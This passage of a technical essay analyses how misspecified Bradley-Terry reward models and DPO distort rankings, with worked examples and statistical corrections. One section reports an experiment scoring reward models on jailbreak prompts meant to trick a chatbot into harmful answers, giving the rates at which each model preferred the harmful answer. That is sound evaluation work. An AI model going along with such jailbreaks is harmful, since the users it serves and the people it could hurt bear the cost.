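Borda count can also favour a compromise that no rater strongly prefers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries (rewards of 0 for short, 1 for medium and 4 for long), a third have the reverse preference (4, 1 and 0), and a third slightly prefer medium (0, 1 and 0). The mean reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But if each rater follows Bradley-Terry, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time overall. A single reward function can reproduce these probabilities exactly by scoring medium 0.013 above the others. A gap this small would barely affect training under a KL penalty, but picking the top-scoring candidate would produce a medium summary every time.

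The researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With these estimates, the Borda count ranks the third answer first, although it is no group's favourite, while the average reward is highest for the fourth. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so this result relies on an assumed choice model. The researchers also selected the question as an illustration.

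Hidden context can also come from mixing objectives. In Anthropic's 2022 data, some comparisons favor the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. They also measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response that raters judged more helpful.

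| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Nobody chose how the combined model weighs the two goals against each other. The weighting depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind happened to be in the data.

### Why single comparisons can't identify rater types

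When raters split on a pair of responses, one anonymous vote from each isn't enough to distinguish noise from real disagreement. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30. Every rater might pick A with probability 70%, or 70% of raters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Or 60% might see no difference and pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties, while the other 40% always prefer A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out the full range of such explanations in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They prove that the votes on a pair determine the average preference, but don't determine the amount of stable disagreement or the share of forced ties unless the vote is unanimous.

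The appropriate response depends on the explanation: more votes for noise, possibly personalised rewards for stable disagreement, and a "no preference" button for forced ties.

Asking the same rater the same question twice distinguishes the three cases. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in all of them. A rater disagrees with their own earlier answer 42% of the time if everyone is equally noisy, 30% of the time if 60% of raters are guessing, and never if preferences are fixed. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two disagreement rates is always half the variance of the raters' stable preferences, on a scale where always choosing A is 1 and always choosing B is −1. They checked their theory only on synthetic data. The theory also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from their stable preference, so a rater who remembers the first answer would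 make noise look like a stable preference.

For the same reason, mean utility can't be recovered. The 55 to 45 vote could also come from a majority that gains 5 and a minority that loses 1, in which case A is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the mean-utility ranking from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data on every pair. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of noisy choice. They also show that two votes from the same person are enough to approximately estimate how much rewards vary between types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback, such as choices among three options. Without it, types are identifiable only under extra assumptions about what they look like.

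### Limited attention and default choices

Even a single rater can break the model, because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing describes this with a formula for the log-odds of choosing one response over another:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*.$$

Here Δ* is the deliberative reward difference, the difference the rater would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much this difference influences the rater's choice. The default η is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as coming first or sounding confident. The formula draws on an economic theory in which people ration their attention because paying attention takes effort, but it does not follow strictly from that theory.

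If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log-odds are the true reward differences multiplied by β. A reward function can then fit the preferences exactly and rank responses correctly.

Defaults are a more insidious problem because they can distort the fitted reward without making the fit look wrong. Suppose the default on each pair is a difference between two numbers, one per response, such as a bonus of 1 for sounding confident. The cycle criterion then holds, and the fitted reward is β times the true reward plus the bonus. If a plain response is better than a confident one by 0.5 and β = 1, the log-odds in its favour are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and raters choose it 38% of the time. If the topic is harder and β falls to 0.25, they choose it only 29% of the time, because inattention shrinks the true difference but not the bonus.

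In the tilted-bar experiment, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of actual quality. This is the kind of shift η describes, although people may also look longer at the option they are already leaning towards.

If attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds usually fail the cycle criterion. This variation causes the reversed ranking in Xing's example, where A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but raters give the comparison of B with C ten times as much attention as the comparison of A with C.

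An evenly split vote is also ambiguous, since the responses may be equally good or the difference may be large but hard to see. Bradley-Terry treats both as a small reward difference. This is worrying for safety, because the flaw that matters may be subtle. More votes don't help, because Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults explains the observed probabilities. The proof allows a separate default for every pair, so the result is less sweeping than it sounds. But even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can explain the data if attention varies freely.

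There is some evidence of such cycles in real votes. In Xing's sample from Chatbot Arena, cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds. In votes simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, that share exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty, and the p-value for the observed share was 0.008. The evidence weakens (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and prompts, so the cycles could come from differences in taste as easily as from uneven attention.

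### When variance wins

A response or system whose quality varies a lot can beat a steadier one that is better on average. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three robot policies, which are programs that control a robot. Each attempt at a task gets a score between 0 and 1, and the policy with the higher score wins the comparison.

- The weak policy scores 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.3.
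- The erratic policy scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 0.7.
- The steady policy scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, with a mean of 0.85.

The erratic policy beats the steady one whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. If attempts are independent and coin flips settle ties, the erratic and steady policies each beat the weak one 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores are then 0.58 for the erratic policy, 0 for the steady one and −0.58 for the weak one. Infinite data would remove the statistical uncertainty in these scores, but the order would still be wrong. Badithela and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the data to measure uncertainty, did not prevent the error, since they only show how precisely the fit estimates the scores it would reach with infinite data.

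The arithmetic is the same as in the 55 to 45 example, except that the variation comes from luck instead of differences between raters. In robotics, evaluators can fix this simply by averaging the scores directly, but a chatbot's helpfulness often has no such score.

### Which failures change the ranking?

Developers who only want to pick the best response can tolerate wrong probabilities if the order is right. A useful condition for this purpose is strong stochastic transitivity, one of several that Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) set out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. It requires that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as each of the other two majorities. Moderate stochastic transitivity is weaker and only requires the majority for A over C to be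 at least as large as the smaller of those two.

Under the strong version, a response that a majority prefers to another also does at least as well as the other against every third response, so its Borda count is higher. So if each response has its own score and raters see all pairs equally often, the fit reproduces the majority ranking. The moderate version does not guarantee this, since Xing's reversed ranking satisfies it.

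Careful and careless raters who share a reward function meet the strong condition, because the pooled majority always grows with the reward difference. Raters also meet it if their utilities differ from the average by random amounts that are independent and identically distributed across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in this second case the fitted model ranks responses by mean utility, provided small deviations can occur.

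The fit can rank options in a different order from their mean utilities when raters' utilities are not identically distributed around those means. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, and raters' utilities are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for the others. A beats B 52.5% of the time and C 64.8% of the time, while B beats C 76.0% of the time. In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility. But averaged over its two opponents, B wins 61.8% of its comparisons and A only 58.7%, so the fit ranks B first.

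The table assumes separate scores and balanced comparisons. The wanted ranking is the one by shared, mean or deliberative reward.

| Source of trouble | Can a reward fit exactly? | Wanted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raters share a reward but differ in care | Usually not | Preserved |
| Raters differ in values | Sometimes | Can reverse |
| Defaults attached to responses, equal attention | Yes | Reverses where the default outweighs the reward |
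| Attention varies between pairs | Usually not | Can reverse, even if every majority is right |
| Some responses vary more in quality | Sometimes | Can reverse |

Different values can even leave no majority ranking at all, since groups that each rank responses consistently can together produce a cycle.

### The wrong curve, with features

Real reward models compute scores from features, so the analysis of balanced comparisons between separately scored responses applies to them only partly. Suppose raters share a linear reward with coefficients η*, and the probability of a choice rises with η*·Δφ along a symmetric curve, called the link function, that isn't logistic. Paul Ruud showed in 1983 that a fit with the wrong link can still recover the direction of η*, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan generalized the result in 1989. The fitted coefficients are then all off by the same positive factor,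 which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

The result needs a condition on the features. Among comparisons with the same true reward difference t, the average difference in every feature must be proportional to t:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\varphi \mid \eta^*\!\cdot\Delta\varphi = t\big] = t\,v \quad\text{for some fixed vector } v.$$

For any candidate coefficients η, replacing η·Δφ in each comparison with its average over all comparisons with the same t can't increase the expected loss, because the logistic loss is convex. Under the condition, that average is a constant times t, which is what a multiple of η* would predict. So some multiple of η* does at least as well as any other coefficients.

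Feature differences satisfy the condition if they follow a multivariate normal distribution or another distribution with elliptical contours. Without it, the ranking can reverse. For example, the half-careful, half-careless raters described earlier might value a unit of style and a unit of safety equally. Half of the comparisons differ only in style, by 1 unit, and half differ only in safety, by 3 units. The pooled log-odds are 1.05 and 1.10, so the fitted coefficients are 1.05 for style and 1.10/3, or 0.37, for safety. The model fits both kinds of comparison perfectly. But if a response is 2 units safer and 1 unit worse in style than the alternative, raters would choose it 74% of the time, while the model predicts 42%.

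A milder departure from the logistic curve distorts the coefficients less. If every rater followed Bradley-Terry but answered at random 10% of the time, the coefficients would be 0.89 and 0.76.

The exact condition is implausible for language-model features. Preference data mix code with prose, refusals with answers, and safety comparisons with style comparisons, and such clusters rarely form an elliptical cloud. Peter Hall and Ker-Chau Li showed in 1993 that in high dimensions the condition holds approximately for most directions. This is a partial defence for a reward model with 4,096 features, but the direction that raters care about is not random. It probably lines up with the distinctions that divide the data into clusters, and if developers train the whole network, the features adapt to the raters' choices.

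The wrong link function is more likely to distort the estimated direction of the reward weights when votes are lopsided than when they are close. Any smooth, symmetric link is nearly a straight line around 50%, so if all choices are near even, using the wrong one makes little difference, whatever the features look like.

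## Why does the fitted reward depend on which responses are compared?

With unlimited data, a fit minimises the divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the comparison distribution. If some parameter value makes the divergence zero on every pair, it minimises this average no matter how often raters see each pair. Otherwise, the fit has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and it gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often. Two teams could then ask the same raters about the same responses, collect unlimited votes, and still get different rewards because they showed the pairs in different proportions.

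### When the target stays put

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity in any regression as well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. For a reward model, the inputs are the prompt and the two responses, and the outcome is the rater's choice.

They also give a condition that is easy to check. The target is the same under every input distribution if one parameter value solves the fitting equations at each input separately, and not only on average. In a linear Bradley-Terry model, the equation for a single pair is

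$$\big(p^* - \sigma(\eta\cdot\Delta\varphi)\big)\,\Delta\varphi = 0,$$

which holds only if the prediction is exactly right or the two responses have identical features. So the target stays put if the model is correct, and otherwise it moves.

If the comparisons have enough coverage, a correct model has a single target, and the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the data estimate it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a correct model recovers the true choice probabilities on the pairs that appear in the data. This result extends to other pairs only if a connected comparison graph or shared features link them to the pairs in the data.

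The raters described earlier answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry with a coefficient of 1 on quality, so a plain Bradley-Terry model is wrong for them. The fitted coefficient was 0.53 when half of the comparisons had a quality gap of 1 and half had a gap of 6. It is 0.89 if every gap is 1, and 0.48 if every gap is 6. The fitted reward ranks the responses in the same order in all three cases, but its scale differs by almost a factor of two, which has the same effect as changing the KL penalty.

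With only one gap in the data, the fit is also perfect, so nothing would look wrong until someone used the first model on a pair with a gap of 6, where it predicts 99.5% and the true figure is 94.8%. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the same point about linear regression, where a straight line approximates a curve well over a narrow range but badly over a wide one. It also warns that two studies with the same variables and model can reach different estimates without either being mistaken, if their inputs are concentrated in different places. With many variables, this difference in inputs may be almost impossible to detect from summary statistics.

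The fitted reward also depends on the mix of prompts. In an earlier example, raters picked the longer response 80% of the time on how-to questions and 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an even mix gave a length coefficient of zero. If 80% of the comparisons involve how-to questions, raters pick the longer response 68% of the time overall, and the coefficient is log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, per unit of length difference. If 80% involve yes-or-no questions, it is −0.75. The raters have the same tastes in both cases, but the first reward model scores longer answers higher on every prompt and the second scores them lower.

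### A cycle in which any response can come first

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Each response has its own score, and $w_{AB}$, $w_{BC}$ and $w_{CA}$ are the shares of comparisons spent on each pair. At the KL projection, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{AB}\big[0.6-\sigma(r_A-r_B)\big] + w_{CA}\big[0.4-\sigma(r_A-r_C)\big] &= 0,\\
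w_{BC}\big[0.6-\sigma(r_B-r_C)\big] + w_{AB}\big[0.4-\sigma(r_B-r_A)\big] &= 0,\\
w_{CA}\big[0.6-\sigma(r_C-r_A)\big] + w_{BC}\big[0.4-\sigma(r_C-r_B)\big] &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

When each pair gets an equal share of the comparisons, the fitted rewards are equal. Each response wins 60% of its comparisons with one opponent and 40% with the other, so equal rewards solve all three equations.

Now let 80% of the comparisons be between A and B, with 10% on each of the other pairs. In the third equation the two shares are equal and cancel, which leaves

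$$\sigma(r_C-r_A)+\sigma(r_C-r_B)=1.$$

Two values of the logistic curve add up to 1 only if their arguments are opposite, so C's reward lies exactly halfway between the other two. Writing d for r(A) − r(B), the first equation becomes

$$0.8\,\big[0.6-\sigma(d)\big]+0.1\,\big[0.4-\sigma(d/2)\big]=0,$$

and its solution is d ≈ 0.33. A therefore scores 0.33 more than B and 0.17 more than C, and ranks first.

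| Preference | True probability | Equal shares | 80% on A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| B over C | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| C over A | 60% | 50% | 46% |

The fit nearly matches the raters' preferences on the pair compared most often, but reverses the majority preference on the other two pairs. If 80% of the comparisons are between B and C instead, the fitted order is B, A, C. If 80% are between C and A, it is C, B, A. Whoever allocates the comparisons can therefore put any of the three responses first, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

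It doesn't take such a lopsided allocation. In the near-even approximation, the fit makes an error in the log-odds on each pair, and these errors are inversely proportional to the pairs' shares. This gives

$$r_A-r_B \;\approx\; 0.405\left(1-\frac{3/w_{AB}}{1/w_{AB}+1/w_{BC}+1/w_{CA}}\right),$$

where 0.405 is the log-odds of a 60% preference. Shares of 40%, 30% and 30% already put A first, ahead of B by about 0.07.

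A symmetric cycle has no correct ranking. Xing's example of a reversed ranking is more troubling because every majority is right, yet equal sampling put B above A, the better response. The flaw in the model makes this reversal possible, but whether it happens depends on how comparisons are allocated. By the same calculation, if the other two pairs have equal shares, the approximation puts A first once more than half of the comparisons are between A and B.

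### Reward as a win rate against the sampling policy

Developers usually sample responses from a policy, which determines the pair shares, rather than setting the shares by hand. A policy that generates A and B 47% of the time each and C 6% of the time produces the 80-10-10 split above, ignoring pairs of identical responses. If raters rarely see C, comparisons involving C have little weight in the fit.

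Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this case. They assume that each response has its own score and that both responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same policy π. They prove that the fitted reward then reproduces each response's average win rate against π:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y\succ z) \;=\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

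The right side increases with r(y), so the fitted reward must rank responses by how often they beat the sampling policy's output. With equal sampling, this is the Borda ranking. In the cycle with the 47-47-6 policy, A wins 54% of the time, C 50% and B 46%, if a response compared with itself counts as half a win. This matches the order from the equations. When the reward model is misspecified, a response's score depends on the responses it was compared with, even though the model appears to score each response on its own.

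A misspecified model provably gives a different reward under some other policy that can write the same responses. Suppose the fit overestimates how often y beats y′. Its errors against y's other opponents must cancel this one in the average. If we halve the policy's probability of writing each response except y′ and give the difference to y′, the error against y′ gets more weight and the other errors get less, so they no longer cancel. The old reward then fails the win-rate condition, so the new fit must be different.

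Munos and colleagues argue that developers could avoid the problem by training a general preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly. Such a model does not have to reduce its predictions to one score per response. If it is flexible enough, its best prediction for each pair is the true probability, however often the pair comes up. They therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model between rounds of training and add new data to it, but would have to relearn a reward model each time.

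A preference model doesn't provide a ranking, so the policy needs another objective. The paper uses the Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the 60% cycle, this policy produces each response a third of the time. The equilibrium depends only on the choice probabilities, not on how often raters saw each pair.

The argument has limits, some of which the paper states. It shows that an unrestricted preference model does not depend on how comparisons are sampled, but neither does a correct reward model. A preference network that is too small or has the wrong structure converges to its own KL projection, weighted by the comparison distribution. With finite data, predictions are also better where comparisons are plentiful, and the guarantee does not cover pairs that the sampling policies never produce. An unrestricted preference model also has more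 to estimate, since 100 responses have 4,950 pairwise probabilities, while a reward model needs only 100 scores.

The advantage is therefore a matter of degree, and Munos and colleagues describe it as a general expectation. Their experiments on text summarisation illustrate how to train a policy this way but do not measure the advantage. Munos and colleagues caution against treating the results as a fair comparison with reward models.

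### DPO projects onto what the policy can express

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives each response an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The fitted reward again depends on which responses are compared, even when raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly, because DPO converges to a projection of their true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express. This projection weights each pair of responses by how often it was compared.

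Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 3 for the best, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the worst. The policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{middle})\propto e^{\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{best})\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst})\propto 1.$$

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The implicit rewards are t for the middle response, −t for the best and 0 for the worst, with t = βθ, up to a shared constant. The true rewards on the same scale are 1, 2 and 0, which no value of t can match. Each pair, taken alone, calls for a different compromise:

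- Raters prefer the middle response to the worst 73% of the time, which calls for t = 1.
- They prefer the best to the middle 73% of the time, which calls for −2t = 1, or t = −0.5.
- They prefer the best to the worst 88% of the time, which calls for t = −2.

The pair counts determine where the projection lies between these values. The table gives the exact solutions for β = 1. Where one pair has 90% of the comparisons, the other two have 5% each.

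| Comparisons | t | Best | Middle | Worst | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Equal counts | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 90% best against middle | −0.49 | 50% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |
| 90% middle against worst | 0.60 | 16% | 54% | 30% | 1.87 |

In the last row, training on unlimited honest votes makes the policy worse. Most of these votes correctly favour the middle response over the worst, but this policy can raise the middle response only by lowering the best one, and too few votes involve the best response to prevent that.

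The reversal begins when comparisons between the middle and worst responses exceed about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common. This could easily happen when good responses are rare. If one policy supplies all the responses and produces the middle and worst ones equally often, the reversal occurs when it produces the best one less than 12% of the time.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage is not enough to prevent DPO's failures, because DPO fails here even though the reference policy generates each response a third of the time. Some earlier work attributed such failures to poor coverage, meaning that the reference policy almost never generates some responses.

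Training in two stages avoids this failure if the separate reward model is accurate. The same one-parameter policy, trained on the true reward with β = 1, would write the best response 66% of the time and earn a mean reward of 2.42. Its mean reward can't fall below the starting value, because leaving the policy unchanged is an option and incurs no penalty. However, a separate reward model that can't express the true reward also learns a weighted projection of it, so two-stage training helps only to the extent that the reward model is less restricted than the policy.

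A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, and the evidence from actual language models is indirect. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and tested whether it scored correct answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, above incorrect ones. Its accuracy rose by 57% relative to the original model when the training pairs came from the same benchmark, but by only 8% when they came from UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B rose by 55% with pairs from that benchmark and fell by 8% with pairs from UltraFeedback. These results would be expected if DPO's target depends on the comparisons, but the data sets also differ in coverage and in who or what judged the answers. The experiment was designed to test a repair called AuxDPO, not to isolate the effect of pair counts.

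### Weighting the data towards a chosen target

Developers who know how they selected their comparisons can correct the proportions afterwards. Let D be the distribution they sampled from and T the one they care about. They multiply the loss on each comparison by the importance weight w = T/D, the pair's probability under T divided by its probability under D. On average, this turns the data they have into the data they wanted:

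$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[w\cdot\text{loss}\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\text{loss}\big].$$

The weighted fit then converges to the KL projection under T. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that these weights are the best in large samples when the model is wrong and the goal is accurate prediction under T. In the cycle, weights of 0.42 on comparisons of A with B and 3.33 on the other comparisons turn the 80-10-10 split into equal shares, and the three rewards are equal again.

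For responses from a language model, the weights are easy to write down. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider comparisons between responses from an initial policy π₁ and a target in which both responses come from a later policy π₂. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the rater's choice are the same in both cases, so they cancel:

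$$w=\frac{\pi_2(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_2(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Both policies assign these probabilities to existing responses, so the correction needs no new votes. Ackermann and colleagues used it to retrain the reward model at intervals as the policy changed. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, the final policies were better than those from standard RLHF or DPO. Ackermann and colleagues attribute part of the usual deterioration during training to the mismatch between the two policies, but they do not claim that fixing it guarantees an optimal policy.

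Weighting corrects the proportions of the comparisons but not the misspecified model, which still predicts 50% in the reweighted cycle for three preferences that are really 60%. Weighting also cannot replace missing comparisons. A language model gives every possible response some positive probability, so the weighting formula is always defined, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not be in the data. The method assumes that raters would answer the same way under either distribution and that developers fixed the sampling rule in advance. If earlier answers influenced later comparisons, the weights must use the propensities at each step.

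The main drawback is higher variance, because a few comparisons with large weights can dominate the fit. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the cycle, it is 42% of the actual number of comparisons, so 1,000 weighted comparisons estimate the reward differences about as precisely, on average, as 420 evenly spread ones.

With language models, weighting can reduce the effective sample size far more, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the later policy makes every token 1% more likely in two responses of 200 tokens each, the weight on that comparison is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the effective sample size is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the actual number, so 50,000 comparisons would count as about 900. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues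 prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a weight limit ten times as high requires about 100 times as much data to keep the same bound.

A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power η between 0 and 1. This makes them less extreme, but the fit then converges to the projection under a distribution proportional to $D^{1-\eta}T^{\eta}$, which lies between the distribution the developers sampled from and the one they wanted.

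Shimodaira showed that if the model is correct, the ordinary unweighted fit is the best choice in large samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves the stronger result that, up to a constant factor, no method does better in the worst case, even when some weights would be unbounded. It also proves that weighting is optimal in this sense under certain kinds of misspecification, provided the weights are bounded. For moderate samples, Shimodaira recommends partial weighting, choosing the amount that minimises an estimate of the prediction error. Developers with little data and a nearly correct model may therefore do better with less weighting, even though the target is then slightly wrong.

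Neither these results nor the votes determine what T should be. A developer who wants to improve the current policy would choose the responses it now writes, and would have to update the weights as the policy changes. One who wants to filter answers for users would choose the prompts that users send. A safety team might give rare but dangerous prompts far more weight than their share of traffic. Buja and colleagues regard the results of such choices as different quantities, not as better or worse estimates of the same one. Weighting every pair equally is also a choice, and in the cycle it is the only one that makes all three responses tie.

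## How wide should the confidence intervals be?

When the model is wrong, the fitted parameter estimates the pseudo-true parameter, with some random error because the sample is finite. The textbook standard error, computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood, gives the typical size of this error correctly only if the model is right and the comparisons are independent. In the examples below, a wrong model changes the standard error by 4% to 15%, while dependence between one rater's comparisons raises it by 70%. We assume for now that developers fixed the rule for choosing pairs in advance and that raters' standards do not change.

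### The sandwich variance

Start with independent comparisons. Write y = 1 if the rater picks the first response and y = 0 otherwise. Each comparison contributes a term to the slope of the log-likelihood, called its score:

$$s(\eta) = \big(y-\sigma(\eta\cdot\Delta\varphi)\big)\,\Delta\varphi.$$

The fit chooses η̂ so that the average score s̄ is zero. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, set out the standard derivation, which expands the average score around the target η° and keeps the first-order term. For Bradley-Terry this gives

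$$0=\bar s(\hat\eta)\;\approx\;\bar s(\eta^\circ)-H\,(\hat\eta-\eta^\circ),\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^{\top}\big],$$

where p is the probability that the model predicts at η°. So the miss, η̂ − η°, is roughly H⁻¹ times the average score at the target. That average is a mean of n independent terms, each with expectation zero, so its variance is J/n with J = E[ssᵀ]. Therefore

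$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\eta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}J\,H^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. The derivation doesn't require the model to be correct. To estimate J, software averages the observed products ssᵀ, so it uses the observed squared errors rather than those the model implies.

Under a correct model, J and H are the same. If the true probability is p*, the expected squared error of a prediction is p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p)², which is the raters' own disagreement plus the squared misfit. When p* = p, this is p(1 − p), the sandwich collapses to H⁻¹, and the textbook formula returns. Otherwise a little algebra gives

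$$J-H=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)(1-2p)\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^{\top}\big].$$

Let p be the model's probability for the response it favours, so that 1 − 2p is negative. Pairs on which raters are less decisive than the model predicts then push J above H, and the usual standard error tends to be too small. Pairs on which they are more decisive have the opposite effect. In the first part of *Models as Approximations*, Buja and his coauthors point out that, for linear regression, the usual and sandwich standard errors can differ by any amount in either direction.

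Take a model with one feature, whose difference is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and raters who pick the response with more of it 70% of the time in both cases. The target solves

$$\big(0.7-\sigma(\eta^\circ)\big)+3\,\big(0.7-\sigma(3\eta^\circ)\big)=0,$$

which gives η° ≈ 0.345 and predictions of 58.6% and 73.8%. Here H is 0.991 and J is 1.063. With 1,000 comparisons, the usual standard error is 0.0318 and the sandwich standard error is 0.0329, about 4% higher. If the true win rates were instead 55% and 95%, the raters would be more decisive than predicted on the pairs that matter most to the fit, and the sandwich standard error would be 15% lower than the usual one.

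Raters' choices contribute 1.05 of the 1.063, and chance variation in how many pairs of each kind are sampled contributes the other 0.013. Buja and colleagues show that the second contribution exists only under misspecification, because otherwise the target doesn't depend on the mix of pairs. Developers who want the projection for exactly the pairs they showed can ignore it. Gao and Ding prove that the sandwich is then conservative. In this example, it overstates the uncertainty by 0.6%.

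In large samples, robust standard errors equal the conventional ones when the model is right and stay valid for the pseudo-true target when it is wrong (*The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, 2025). In small samples, they are noisier than the conventional ones and often too small, because the fit partly adapts to the errors used to estimate J.

### Twenty comparisons from one rater

A rater who likes long answers will probably pick the longer response again and again, so the scores of that rater's comparisons lean the same way. If each rater makes m comparisons and any two of their scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

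$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.7.

| Standard error of η̂ with 1,000 comparisons | Value |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.0318 |
| Sandwich, independent comparisons | 0.0329 |
| Sandwich, 50 raters with 20 comparisons each | 0.056 |

Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced a correction in 1986 that sums the scores of each rater's comparisons before squaring them. If a rater's scores are positively correlated, the sums tend to be larger and the estimate of J rises. The method makes no assumption about how a rater's comparisons depend on each other, but it needs many independent raters.

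Additional comparisons from the same raters reduce the variance less and less. If comparisons by the same rater have correlation ρ, the variance with R raters never falls below that of R/ρ independent comparisons. For example, 40 raters with ρ = 0.1 are worth at most 400 independent comparisons, however many they label. This limit applies if the estimand is the preferences of people like these raters. If the 40 raters themselves define the standard, their persistent tastes are part of the estimand and should not widen the interval.

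Comparisons on the same prompt can also be correlated, even if each comes from a different person. In the earlier example, raters picked the longer response 80% of the time on how-to questions and 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the fitted length coefficient was zero. The score on length averages +0.3 on every how-to prompt and −0.3 on every yes-or-no prompt, with an overall variance of 0.25, so two comparisons on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Six comparisons per prompt would multiply the variance of the estimated coefficient by 2.8. A correct model has no average error on any prompt, so this correlation comes from the misspecification.

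When comparisons share raters and prompts in a crossed pattern, a two-way formula adds the variance estimate clustered by rater to the one clustered by prompt. It then subtracts the estimate clustered by rater-prompt pair, which the sum counts twice.

Correlated pairs caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit. Putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and dividing their loss by the number of pairs fixed this, but it does not produce a standard error. It also changes the target slightly, because a ranking of nine responses now counts as much as a ranking of four.

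### An interval for a reward difference

Individual coefficients of a reward model rarely mean much, and scores have no natural zero, so the useful interval is for the difference between two responses to one prompt. Let δ be their feature difference and V̂ the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients, preferably from the clustered sandwich. The 95% interval is

$$\delta\cdot\hat\eta\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\hat V\,\delta}.$$

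The earlier two-feature model had coefficients of 0.3 per hundred words and −1.2 per factual error. Suppose their standard errors are 0.05 and 0.20, with a correlation of −0.5. A response that is 200 words longer and contains one more error has an estimated reward difference of −0.6. The variance of this estimate is 4 × 0.0025 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.26. Applying the logistic function to both ends gives an interval of 28% to 44% for the probability that raters prefer the longer response. Leaving out the covariance term, −0.02, would make the reward interval almost 30% wider.

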